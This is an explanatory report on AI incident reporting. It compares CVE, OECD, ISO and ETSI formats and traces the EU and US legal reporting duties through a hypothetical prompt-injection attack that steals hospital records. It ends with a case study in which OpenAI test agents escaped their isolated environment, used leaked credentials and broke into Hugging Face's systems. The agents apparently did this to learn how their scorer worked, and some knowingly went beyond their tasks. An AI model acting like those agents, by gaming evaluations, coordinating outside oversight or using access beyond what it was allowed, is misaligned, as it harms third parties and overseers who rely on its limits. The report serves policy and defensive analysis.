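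NVIDIA and the CVE Program's AI working group hold that most of these cases are flaws in applications, which the old processes can handle. The Cylance bypass partly supports this. On this view, the antivirus product relied too much on one model, and CERT/CC accordingly advised developers to combine machine learning with traditional detection methods. The process was also quick. Cylance acknowledged the flaw and issued a patch within three days of publication, CERT/CC published its note eleven days after that, and CISA issued an alert the next day.

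But the researchers bypassed coordinated disclosure because they didn't think they had found a software vulnerability. CERT/CC's note lists no CVE identifier, and all its CVSS values are blank. These problems look fixable. Clearer guidance might have persuaded the researchers to contact the company first, and the CVE list accepts some detection failures. One example is CVE-2023-20071, which lets attackers get past the policies of the Snort detection engine in several Cisco products. GCVE lists it under the weakness type for altered inputs.

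The prediction of failure therefore seems too strong for vulnerabilities. A separate record for incidents is easier to justify, but the reason has little to do with AI, since the CVE list doesn't describe break-ins at ordinary websites either. The application view is least helpful for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, because the application may contain no error to correct. The vulnerability form could hold the model's version, its system prompt and the wording of the jailbreak, and the person filling it in wouldn't first have to decide whether the jailbreak violated a security policy.

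## Common report formats from the OECD, ISO and ETSI

Bieringer and colleagues wrote their questions for people who investigate attacks. Governments have backed a different list, the common reporting framework that the OECD published in February 2025. It starts from harm and applies whether or not anyone attacked the AI system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are turning it into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. ETSI has used it for one part of AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE). The first two parts of AICIE appeared in March 2026, but the security part apparently did not.

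### From 88 criteria to three projects

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal collected 88 criteria from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three schemes or added an essential detail. This left 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They wanted to let policymakers compare incidents across countries, and argued that aligning national forms after each country had written its own would be costly.

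The selection method helps explain why the framework's 29 criteria don't include the exploited vulnerability. None of the four schemes is a security catalogue like the CVE list or MITRE ATLAS, so such a criterion was unlikely to appear three times. It could still have been included as an essential detail, but it wasn't. Perset and colleagues accept that some regions or contexts may need further guidelines, for example on causes and mitigations.

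In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI to make the framework an international standard. The proposal, which BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* reproduces, claimed that the framework covered cybersecurity incidents and would complement the reporting schemes of other fields. The working draft, which project editor Michael Garris describes in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, has 36 data elements in five categories. The largest category describes the incident and its harm. The draft doesn't settle who must report an incident, when, or to whom.

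Garris's team has compared the draft with the CVE Program, ATLAS and reporting schemes for medical devices and consumer products. The team intends the standard to cover what those schemes already record, add a description of the AI system and the harm, and stay compatible with the OECD's framework. The target date is October 2027. In June 2026 ISO still listed the standard as under development, so nobody can claim to comply with it yet.

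ETSI's project began closer to software security. In May 2025, *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) described it as a response to "the many requirements for common vulnerability reporting" that included a "Common Incident Scoring System". Cadzow chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI. The two published parts contain no scoring system, and their incident record comes from the OECD.

Regulators may give the OECD's list more weight. The European Commission has said that it aims to align its approach to reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act with the OECD's framework.

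### Incident, hazard and serious incident

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) adopts the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard. Both definitions refer to the same four kinds of harm as Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an AI security incident. ETSI's definition of a serious incident also draws on the AI Act.

| Term | What the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must do |
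|---|---|
| Hazard | Plausibly be able to lead to one of the four harms |
| Incident | Directly or indirectly lead to one of them |
| Serious incident | Lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

An incident under these definitions does not require an attacker or a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can cause an incident, and so can a thief who steals data through a prompt injection. EchoLeak, which Aim Labs demonstrated, would be a hazard rather than an incident because it has no known victims.

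The reference to EU law is odd in a format that ETSI calls global. For example, if a recruitment system in Lyon breaks an EU rule against discrimination, that is a serious incident, but the same behavior in Toronto is an ordinary incident unless it meets one of the other conditions.

A bigger difficulty is that the ISO draft defines an incident more broadly, as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and explicitly includes near misses. A database with 40 incidents and 60 hazards in ETSI's format could therefore have up to 100 incidents under the ISO definition. The total could be lower because some hazards, such as an exposed server that nobody has attacked, may not count as events. Anyone who combines the two kinds of data will need to separate actual from possible harm again.

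### Part 1: a directory

A record in Part 1 of AICIE describes a place to find information about incidents, not an incident itself. ETSI designed it this way because there is no common way to discover the existing databases, and they can't easily exchange data. Each record has seven fields, five of them required. The last column gives ETSI's sample entry, which describes the Part 1 document itself.

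| Field | Required | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the format | Yes | 1.0.1 |
| Type of resource | Yes | spec |
| Name | Yes | ETSI TS 104 158-1, with its full title |
| Address | Yes | A link to ETSI's website |
| Contact | Yes | ETSI Secretariat, with postal and email addresses |
| Access restrictions | No | Blank, meaning public |
| Additional details | No | "ETSI implementation specification for AICIE resource records" |

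The type can be a technical specification ("spec"), a repository of reports, "enrichment" such as a bill of materials for an AI system, or another directory, which ETSI calls a "list". This last type makes the system decentralised. If a Finnish response team publishes a directory containing its own repository and a link to ETSI's directory, a program can start from the Finnish directory, follow the link, read ETSI's entries, and continue to any directories listed there. It can also copy everything it finds. The Finnish team doesn't need permission to take part, and a closed group can run a private directory in the same way.

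ETSI credits this design to GCVE, but AICIE has no equivalent of the numbers that keep two GCVE authorities from issuing the same identifier.

The published document also looks unfinished. In ETSI's sample, the address of its own collection of AICIE resources is followed by "TBD". The printed schema, which software should be able to use to check a record, is missing a comma and a closing brace, so a program can't read it. Both are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody tested the printed version before publication.

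### Part 2: a record of harm

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the format of the incident report itself, a "common container" of 30 fields. One field gives the version of the format, and the other 29 match the OECD's criteria one for one.

| Group | Fields | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Format version, title, description, the AI system's role, submitter, date of first occurrence, country, supporting material, product and version, developer or deployer | All but date, country, product and developer |
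| Harm | Severity, type, amount, unintended or wrongful use | Severity and type |
| People | Affected parties, human rights, AI principles affected | None |
| Economic setting | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and model | Link to training data, link to the model, usage rights, involvement of several AI systems | None |
| Tasks | Tasks of the system, level of autonomy | None |
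| Response | Action taken, steps to reproduce, other information | None |

This format would suit policymakers, who could use it to find incidents that harmed children, involved a healthcare provider and came from a system acting without human oversight. Security responders need different information, and little of it would appear in a record of ShadowRay, the takeover of servers running the Ray framework.

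| What the responder needs | ShadowRay | Closest AICIE field |
|---|---|---|
| Attack technique | Sending programs to an interface that required no login | Description |
| Exploited vulnerability | CVE-2023-48022 | Other information |
| Indicators of compromise | Addresses and code repositories that the attackers used | Supporting material |
| Defences at the time | No effective barrier to the public internet | Description |
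| Whether the attack is continuing | A second campaign followed | Other information |

Indicators of compromise are traces that defenders can look for in their own systems, such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They are often the most urgent part of a security report because another victim can search for them the same day.

A reporter could put all this in the free-text fields. That might be enough for the vulnerability, since a program can easily recognise a CVE identifier. Free text works badly for techniques, because different reporters will describe the same attack differently. It works even worse for indicators, because a program that extracts every network address from a description may collect the victim's address along with the attacker's.

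ETSI also introduced errors when it copied the OECD's lists. The OECD's five severity levels end with "disaster". ETSI defines that term in Part 1, but the severity list in Part 2 omits it and includes "incident" twice. ETSI's list of AI system tasks omits "content generation", which covers most of what image generators do. The text of the standard allows reporters to write in a missing answer, but the schema permits only the listed values, so software that followed the schema would reject some reports that the text allows.

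### Why attacks need different information

ETSI says that while preparing AICIE it found a "basic bifurcation" between the information needed for AI safety and for AI security. It also identified three groups of users: independent collectors of incidents, governments with their own repositories, and companies dealing with vulnerabilities in their AI products. AICIE's 30 fields suit the first two groups much better than the third.

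*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI site, argues that safety and security incidents should be treated differently. Its example is a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human. To assess that failure, an investigator needs to know who was harmed and how. If burglars exploit the same fault in a home security camera by altering their faces to avoid detection, the investigator also needs to know how easily someone can copy the trick, how many people know about it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its components.

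Whether an attack method is already public affects who should see the report. Publishing an unknown method could help attackers, which is why coordinated disclosure keeps a software flaw private until there is a fix. Once attackers know the method, a public warning does more good than harm. AICIE's incident record has no field for whether the method is already public or who may read the report. The directory has an access field, but it applies to a whole repository, not to individual reports.

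The post also warns that detailed questions about attackers would make it harder to report a robot accident or a human rights violation. It therefore proposes either adding conditional security fields to the OECD's framework or flagging security incidents and handling them in a parallel process.

The argument for extra fields is convincing, but the case for a parallel process is weaker because people often can't tell at first which kind of incident they have. In one case the post lists, someone allegedly sent fraudulent prompts through a dashboard to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. The agent's owner would at first have seen only that the money was gone, which could also have resulted from a mistaken trade or a stolen password. The post notes this problem and recommends a clear route from safety reports to security reports. Adding security questions to an existing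 report would be simpler, since the reporter wouldn't have to start again. FLARE-AI already works like this, showing further questions based on the first answers.

The post gives its writers' views, not the OECD's. The writers acknowledge Bieringer and five other designers of the practitioner taxonomy as collaborators on a related paper, so the post isn't independent support for that taxonomy.

### The missing security part

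Both published parts of AICIE mention a Part 3, the "Security Container", but neither describes its contents or gives a publication date. In June 2026, the ETSI committee's web page, *TC SAI*, listed Parts 1 and 2 among its standards but not Part 3. The list is only a selection, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but there is no sign elsewhere that ETSI had published Part 3 by then.

This helps to explain Bieringer and colleagues' claim that their taxonomy has "served as the scientific basis for an established industry standard". The published parts don't fit that description. Part 1 credits GCVE. Part 2 credits the OECD and, more vaguely, other researchers, but its only field beyond the OECD's criteria is the version number. Part 2 lacks the links between vulnerabilities and incidents and the questions about defences that are central to the practitioner taxonomy.

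The claim almost certainly concerns Part 3. In the same paper, Bieringer and colleagues say that their proposal was chosen in late 2025 as the basis for a "security information exchange standard", which matches the title of Part 3, not Part 2. In early 2026, as part of this work, they were still asking another 20 experts how to extend the taxonomy to AI agents. They also discuss what could happen "if" the taxonomy is accepted as an ETSI standard. "Established" therefore seems premature, though ETSI may well adopt much of their work.

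If Part 3 follows the taxonomy closely, it will fill two of the three main gaps in Part 2, because the taxonomy has a field for the attack method and links each incident to the vulnerabilities behind it. The taxonomy has no field for indicators of compromise, so ETSI would need to add one or refer to an existing format for sharing them. The scoring system that Cadzow announced may take longer, because Bieringer and colleagues mention severity scores only as something to explore once the taxonomy has been accepted.

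### A directory or a numbered list

Bieringer and colleagues also want every AI security incident to have a unique label, and a governing body similar to the CVE Numbering Authorities to oversee reviewing and labelling. AICIE has no such body. Part 1 defines an "AI common incident expression identifier" that uniquely identifies an incident, but neither part includes a field for it.

Researchers cannot reliably count incidents across repositories that don't share identifiers. Suppose one repository has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 60 appear in both. Together they cover 120 incidents, but a researcher who adds the totals gets 180. Finding the overlap requires comparing titles and descriptions, and two editors may give the same attack different titles.

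The overlap also helps the researcher estimate how many incidents both repositories missed. If the two find incidents independently, the true total is roughly 100 × 80 ÷ 60, or 133, which suggests that both missed about 13. Repositories that draw on the same newspapers tend to miss the same incidents, so the true total is probably higher. The researcher needs to know which records match to make even this rough estimate.

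AICIE also handles disputes poorly. The CVE entry for the Ray flaw shows that somebody contests it. Under AICIE, a company that disagreed with a report could publish a reply in its own repository and list it as enrichment, but nothing would lead readers from the report to the reply. Outdated information could also persist, because directory entries have no date and a program can't tell which of two differing copies is newer. ETSI says that exchanging security information involves establishing trust between the parties and protecting the integrity of the data, but Parts 1 and 2 deal mainly with describing and finding information.

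In return, AICIE is open to almost anyone. A regulator that must keep reports confidential can list its repository as restricted, while a volunteer project can publish everything. Each can keep its own format and definition of an incident. No single funder can put the whole system at risk, as seemed possible for the CVE Program in 2025. No gatekeeper can exclude a report because a company objects, which is a concern after the rejection of the second CVE identifier for Ray.

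A directory is a more realistic design than a central list, which would be harder to run for incidents than for vulnerabilities. A CNA can ask a product's maker to reproduce a flaw, but no single company can say who was harmed by an attack on hundreds of servers, or whether it was one incident or many. Governments are also unlikely to let a foreign body determine what happened in an attack on their hospitals.

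It could still have identifiers, because each repository could use its own prefix, as GCVE's authorities do, and number its incidents without asking anyone. A second field could list the numbers that other repositories had given to what appears to be the same event, with a level of confidence in the match. Editors would still have to match the incidents, but they could publish their matches for others to use, and a repository that disagreed could publish its own.

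## Legal duties to report: one breach under AI law and cybersecurity law

Filing an AICIE record and answering Bieringer and colleagues' questions are voluntary, but several laws now require companies to report some of the same events to a regulator. A hypothetical attack shows how well these laws fit together.

A company in Dublin sells hospitals an AI assistant that reads email and manages appointments. The assistant runs as a program on each hospital's computers, connects to the company's servers, and uses another developer's language model. An attacker sends a hospital in Porto an email containing a prompt injection. The assistant sends the attacker 40,000 patients' records and cancels a week of appointments, and staff spend two days booking appointments by hand. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, the hospital and the company both establish that this was an attack.

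| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | First deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Supplier | Active exploitation of a flaw in the product, or a severe security incident | National response team and ENISA | 24 hours | ENISA's web form |
| NIS2 (EU) | Hospital, perhaps also supplier | Significant disruption, loss or damage | National response team or regulator | 24 hours | National form |
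| GDPR (EU) | Hospital | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours | National form |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Supplier, if the system is high-risk | Serious harm | National market surveillance authority or the EU's AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Commission's draft template |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (EU) | Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident involving the model | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Commission's template for general-purpose models |
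| SB 53 (California) | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State form |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | State AI office | 72 hours | State form |

### The supplier's first 24 hours

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. The assistant falls under the Act because it includes a program that customers install, and its servers count as part of the product. If the hospital used the assistant only through a browser, the Act might not apply, since it generally leaves pure cloud services to NIS2. The Act also excludes medical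 devices.

According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a supplier must report a vulnerability once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't qualify (Mondaq, *Ready, respond, report*, 2026). Microsoft would therefore not have had to report EchoLeak under this rule, since only researchers are known to have used it, whereas the Porto attack clearly qualifies.

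It could also count as a "severe incident", a category that covers events that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, and events that could introduce malicious code. The supplier must choose between "vulnerability" and "incident" on the form, and the choice affects when the final report is due. For a vulnerability, the deadline is 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is a month after the 72-hour notification. If the Dublin company blocks the attack on 9 December, it has until 23 December to file a final report on a vulnerability, or until about 10 January for a severe incident.

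The word "mitigating" is helpful for AI products because nobody can promise a complete fix for prompt injection. A new approval step before the assistant sends data would be enough to start the 14 days. It's less clear what the supplier must do if an attacker gets past that step in January with a paraphrase of the same email.

The reporting deadlines run from when the supplier becomes aware of the attack, which the Commission's guidance interprets as having a "reasonable degree of certainty" after a prompt initial assessment (Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). This assessment can be difficult when the product is an AI assistant. A week of cancelled appointments might be the result of an attack or an ordinary mistake by the model, and the supplier may have to read the prompts to find out. Breaches of the Act, including missed deadlines, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5%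 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

All these reports go through ENISA's Single Reporting Platform, which opened on the day the duty began. The supplier selects the response team of the country where it mainly makes decisions about its products' security, which is Ireland in this case. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), this will usually be the location of an engineering site, not the headquarters. The Irish team forwards the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. A supplier that picks the wrong country may have to file again, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). The platform launched in English only, and it has no API, so suppliers have to type each report into a web page.

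The first warning has only five compulsory fields for a vulnerability: the type of notification, its stage, the manufacturer, the product and a title. The supplier must also list the EU countries where the product is available, if it knows them. It can leave the nature of the flaw and of the exploit until the 72-hour report, and the severity, impact and full description until the final report. No field covers the model, its version or the text of the prompt, so the supplier would have to put these in the general descriptions.

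### What the hospital owes

NIS2 is a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, including larger hospitals, and each EU country puts it into its own law. An organisation must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to its services, serious financial loss, or considerable damage to others. Two days without a booking system would probably meet this threshold. The hospital must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The supplier may also have to report under NIS2 if it counts as a cloud or managed service provider.

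The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies because patient records were stolen. The hospital decides why and how it uses patients' data, so it has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Health records are sensitive enough that the hospital would almost certainly have to tell the patients as well. The supplier only has to tell the hospital.

By Thursday morning, the two organisations have made five filings. The supplier has sent a warning and a notification under the Cyber Resilience Act. The hospital has sent a warning and a notification under NIS2, plus a data breach notice. These laws would apply even if the assistant were not AI.

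### Whether the AI Act's high-risk duty applies yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a reproduction of the law's text, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when suppliers of high-risk AI systems must start reporting serious incidents. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Both dates have a basis in the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter. The duty to report, Article 73, is in a later chapter, so its date didn't move. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1. In December 2026 the duty to report is therefore formally in force without the classification it relies on. The central bank's dates are the better guide in practice.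 The first covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the second covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even in 2028, the Act's high-risk rules might not apply to the Porto assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary appointment booking. Under the omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

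Suppose the assistant also ranks emergency patients and the rules apply to it. The supplier would then have to report if the attack directly or indirectly led to one of the four serious harms in the Act's definition, which ETSI copied almost word for word.

- **Health:** The attack counts if a cancelled operation leaves a patient seriously worse off. The limit is 15 days, or 10 if somebody dies.
- **Critical infrastructure:** A disruption must be "serious and irreversible". Two days of booking by hand probably isn't irreversible. The limit would be two days.
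- **Fundamental rights:** The event must involve an infringement of EU law that protects them, such as data protection law. The theft doesn't prove one, because a hospital can lose data despite adequate security.
- **Property or the environment:** Nothing in the example suggests serious harm to either.

The report normally goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the omnibus, a supplier that also developed the underlying model would report to the AI Office instead, with some exceptions, including AI related to medical devices.

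The Commission had to publish guidance on these duties by August 2025. It produced a draft and a template that September (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)), and Latvijas Banka's page still lists the guidance as a draft. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry had criticised the vague terms in the Act's definition. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft would give hospitals and other users 24 hours to tell the supplier about a serious incident. The draft also limits duplicate reports, which creates a new problem because a supplier of a high-risk system in a sector with equivalent duties, such as those under NIS2, would report only infringements of fundamental rights to the AI regulator.

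In the Porto case, the AI regulator might then hear about the stolen data but not about a patient who was harmed. The draft follows the Act in making this exception for "equivalent" reporting duties, but it's doubtful that NIS2's duties are equivalent. A NIS2 report mainly concerns the disruption of a service, so a cybersecurity team can do a lot with it without ever asking why the model followed instructions in an email.

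Article 73 also requires the supplier to tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A supplier under attack will want to change the system prompt within the hour, but it would be wise to first save the old prompt, the model version and the logs, and to send the authority an incomplete report, which the Act allows.

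### The developer of the underlying model

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that haven't signed must still report under Article 55.

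act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. An update follows every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Developers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. That would suit a prompt injection that hits 30 hospitals, though it would also make the reports harder to count. act legal observes that the Commission's template ought to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. ENISA's form has one.

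The five-day category specifically includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. But the Act defines a serious incident by its four harms, and a security breach isn't one of them. Stolen weights could count as serious harm to property. A breach that causes no loss is harder to fit into that definition, and a developer could argue that the Code goes further than the Act. Commentators already disagree about real cases. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required the company's report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission was nonetheless questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

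The developer's position in the Porto attack is uncertain. Its model was involved because it followed the attacker's instructions, but the supplier had given the model access to the records and a way to send them out. The CVE Program's AI working group would probably call this a flaw in the application. The developer may also not know about the attack unless the supplier tells it.

### California and New York

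California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
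- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

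The Porto attack falls far short of this. If a patient were injured, someone might argue that a hijacked assistant is a "loss of control", which the law doesn't define, but the phrase more naturally describes a model that escapes its developer's control. The first item on the list is more surprising, because it means that under SB 53 a developer needn't report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone gets hurt. Such a theft is about the most serious AI security incident there is, and the EU's Code would require the developer to report it within five days.

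New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have covered stolen weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. For security events, the broader definition would have been more useful than the shorter deadline, because the time to act on stolen weights is before anybody uses them.

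### Harm or exploitation

The same event can therefore require an urgent report under one law and no report under another. The table below gives the likely answers, and its Article 73 column assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrate a prompt injection that nobody has used | No | No | No | No | No |
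| The Porto attack | Yes | Yes | Only if high-risk and seriously harmful | Possibly | No |
| A triage system makes a fatal mistake, with no attacker | No | Usually no | Yes | Possibly | No |
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Usually no | Possibly | No | Yes | No |

Cybersecurity laws mostly base the duty to report on whether someone has exploited a product or disrupted a service. Other users of the same product may be attacked next, so a report is useful on the first day, before anyone has measured the damage. AI laws mostly base the duty on whether someone was hurt or a disaster has become more likely. That test works for the fatal triage mistake, which a response team could do little about, but it works poorly for attacks because the harm may become visible only months after the theft, if at all.

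No law in the table requires a report on the first event, although defenders could most easily act on that one before anyone gets hurt. Suppliers and researchers can report such flaws voluntarily. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses on its platform, but not in the first release.

### Identifiers and publicity

None of these laws requires a CVE identifier. ENISA's form has optional fields for a CVE identifier and for one from the EU's own vulnerability database. Making them optional is sensible, since a supplier may have to report before anyone has assigned a number. National NIS2 forms may have a similar field. The NIS2 directive itself calls for indicators of compromise, where available, within 72 hours, which AICIE's incident record does not call for. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether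 it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

The numbers are optional, so the supplier's report to the Irish team and the hospital's report to the Portuguese authority may share no identifier. An analyst would then have to notice that both describe the same attack.

The public will see even less, because the reports themselves stay with the authorities. A response team can delay passing a report to other countries if sharing it would create a greater security risk. The supplier must tell affected users, and the hospital must tell its patients. ENISA adds vulnerabilities to the European database once they have a fix, and must publish a report on trends every two years, the first by September 2028. California exempts its reports from public records requests and will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Authorities are therefore starting to collect the first-hand accounts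 that public databases lack, but most of these accounts won't reach those databases.

### One report or several

Five filings in three days is a lot for a hospital rebooking patients by hand and a supplier trying to stop the attack. Much of each filing repeats the same information about what happened, when, to which product, and how the organisation responded. ENISA's platform lets a company file once and leave the authorities to share the report across borders. A combined report would extend this across laws, and a single case number would solve the matching problem.

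In November 2025, the Commission proposed something similar, a single entry point run by ENISA for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and several other laws, but not the AI Act. The entry point doesn't exist yet. The proposal is part of a separate package on data and cybersecurity, which Freshfields (2026) expects to be agreed only in the first half of 2027.

Regulators need different facts at different times. A response team needs the attacker's addresses immediately, even if many of the details turn out to be wrong. A data protection authority needs to know how many people's records were stolen and what might happen to those people. An AI regulator needs to know why the model behaved as it did, which can take weeks of testing. CSET's proposed components for mandatory AI incident reports include the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. This information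 would serve an investigation well, but nobody could provide all of it in 24 hours.

Even with a combined form, each organization would still know only part of the incident. The hospital knows which patients lost appointments, the supplier has the prompts, and the model's developer can test whether other customers are exposed. Companies may also write more cautiously if every regulator that can fine them reads the same text.

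These are good objections to one long form, but not to a shared first page. The early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act requires only a few facts, which almost any regulator could use. The supplier or the hospital could file that page once, receive a case number, and then answer each authority's questions by that authority's deadline. The other organisation would quote the same number. The page should also include a question about whether an AI system was involved, because an AI regulator could not otherwise pick out the Porto attack from thousands of ordinary break-ins.

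## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: an incident in which AI agents were the attackers

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't yet know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing them, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face. The Porto attack, by contrast, started with an email that a person wrote.

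### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran its models as agents in isolated environments, without the safeguards it uses in its products. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

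On 8 July the agents reached the public internet through JFrog's Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Two days later an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of machines.

By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for databases, a private network and Hugging Face's internal messaging. One agent proposed a change to the company's source code, but it never reached users. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

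The size of the attack is known mainly from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

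These figures are estimates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

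At first OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own tests. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to a collection of stolen credentials, and the next day Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Both investigations also found the same outside storage account.

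### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating by agents that couldn't solve their ExploitGym tasks and went looking for the solutions online. Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation. Some of the 898 tasks seem to be impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

METR instead thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the piece of data that proves a task is solved, so they had little need for an answer key. However, they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained that data. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

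METR's explanation has better support because the investigators read the messages in which agents planned the attack. It may not apply to every agent, since OpenAI reports that some downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, another security benchmark, and those agents may well have been looking for answers.

Nobody has reported any sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. The answer to a single yes-or-no question about intent can't convey both the apparent lack of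 malice and the fact that some agents knowingly went beyond their tasks.

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one published account of the attack later replaced its stronger language about answer keys with a more cautious statement. He argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what each organisation knew at the time. An incident record would need the same dated history, particularly for uncertain fields such as motive.

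### The software flaws and their CVE records

The agents used several conventional vulnerabilities, some against Hugging Face and others only against OpenAI's own systems.

| What the agents did | Weak point | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from the test environment | Artifactory | Probably, but not publicly matched |
| Used other people's accounts | Credentials left in public | Not applicable |
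| Ran code at Hugging Face | Two flaws in its dataset processing | None named in its disclosure |
| Stored an altered software image inside OpenAI | Artifactory | CVE-2026-66384 |
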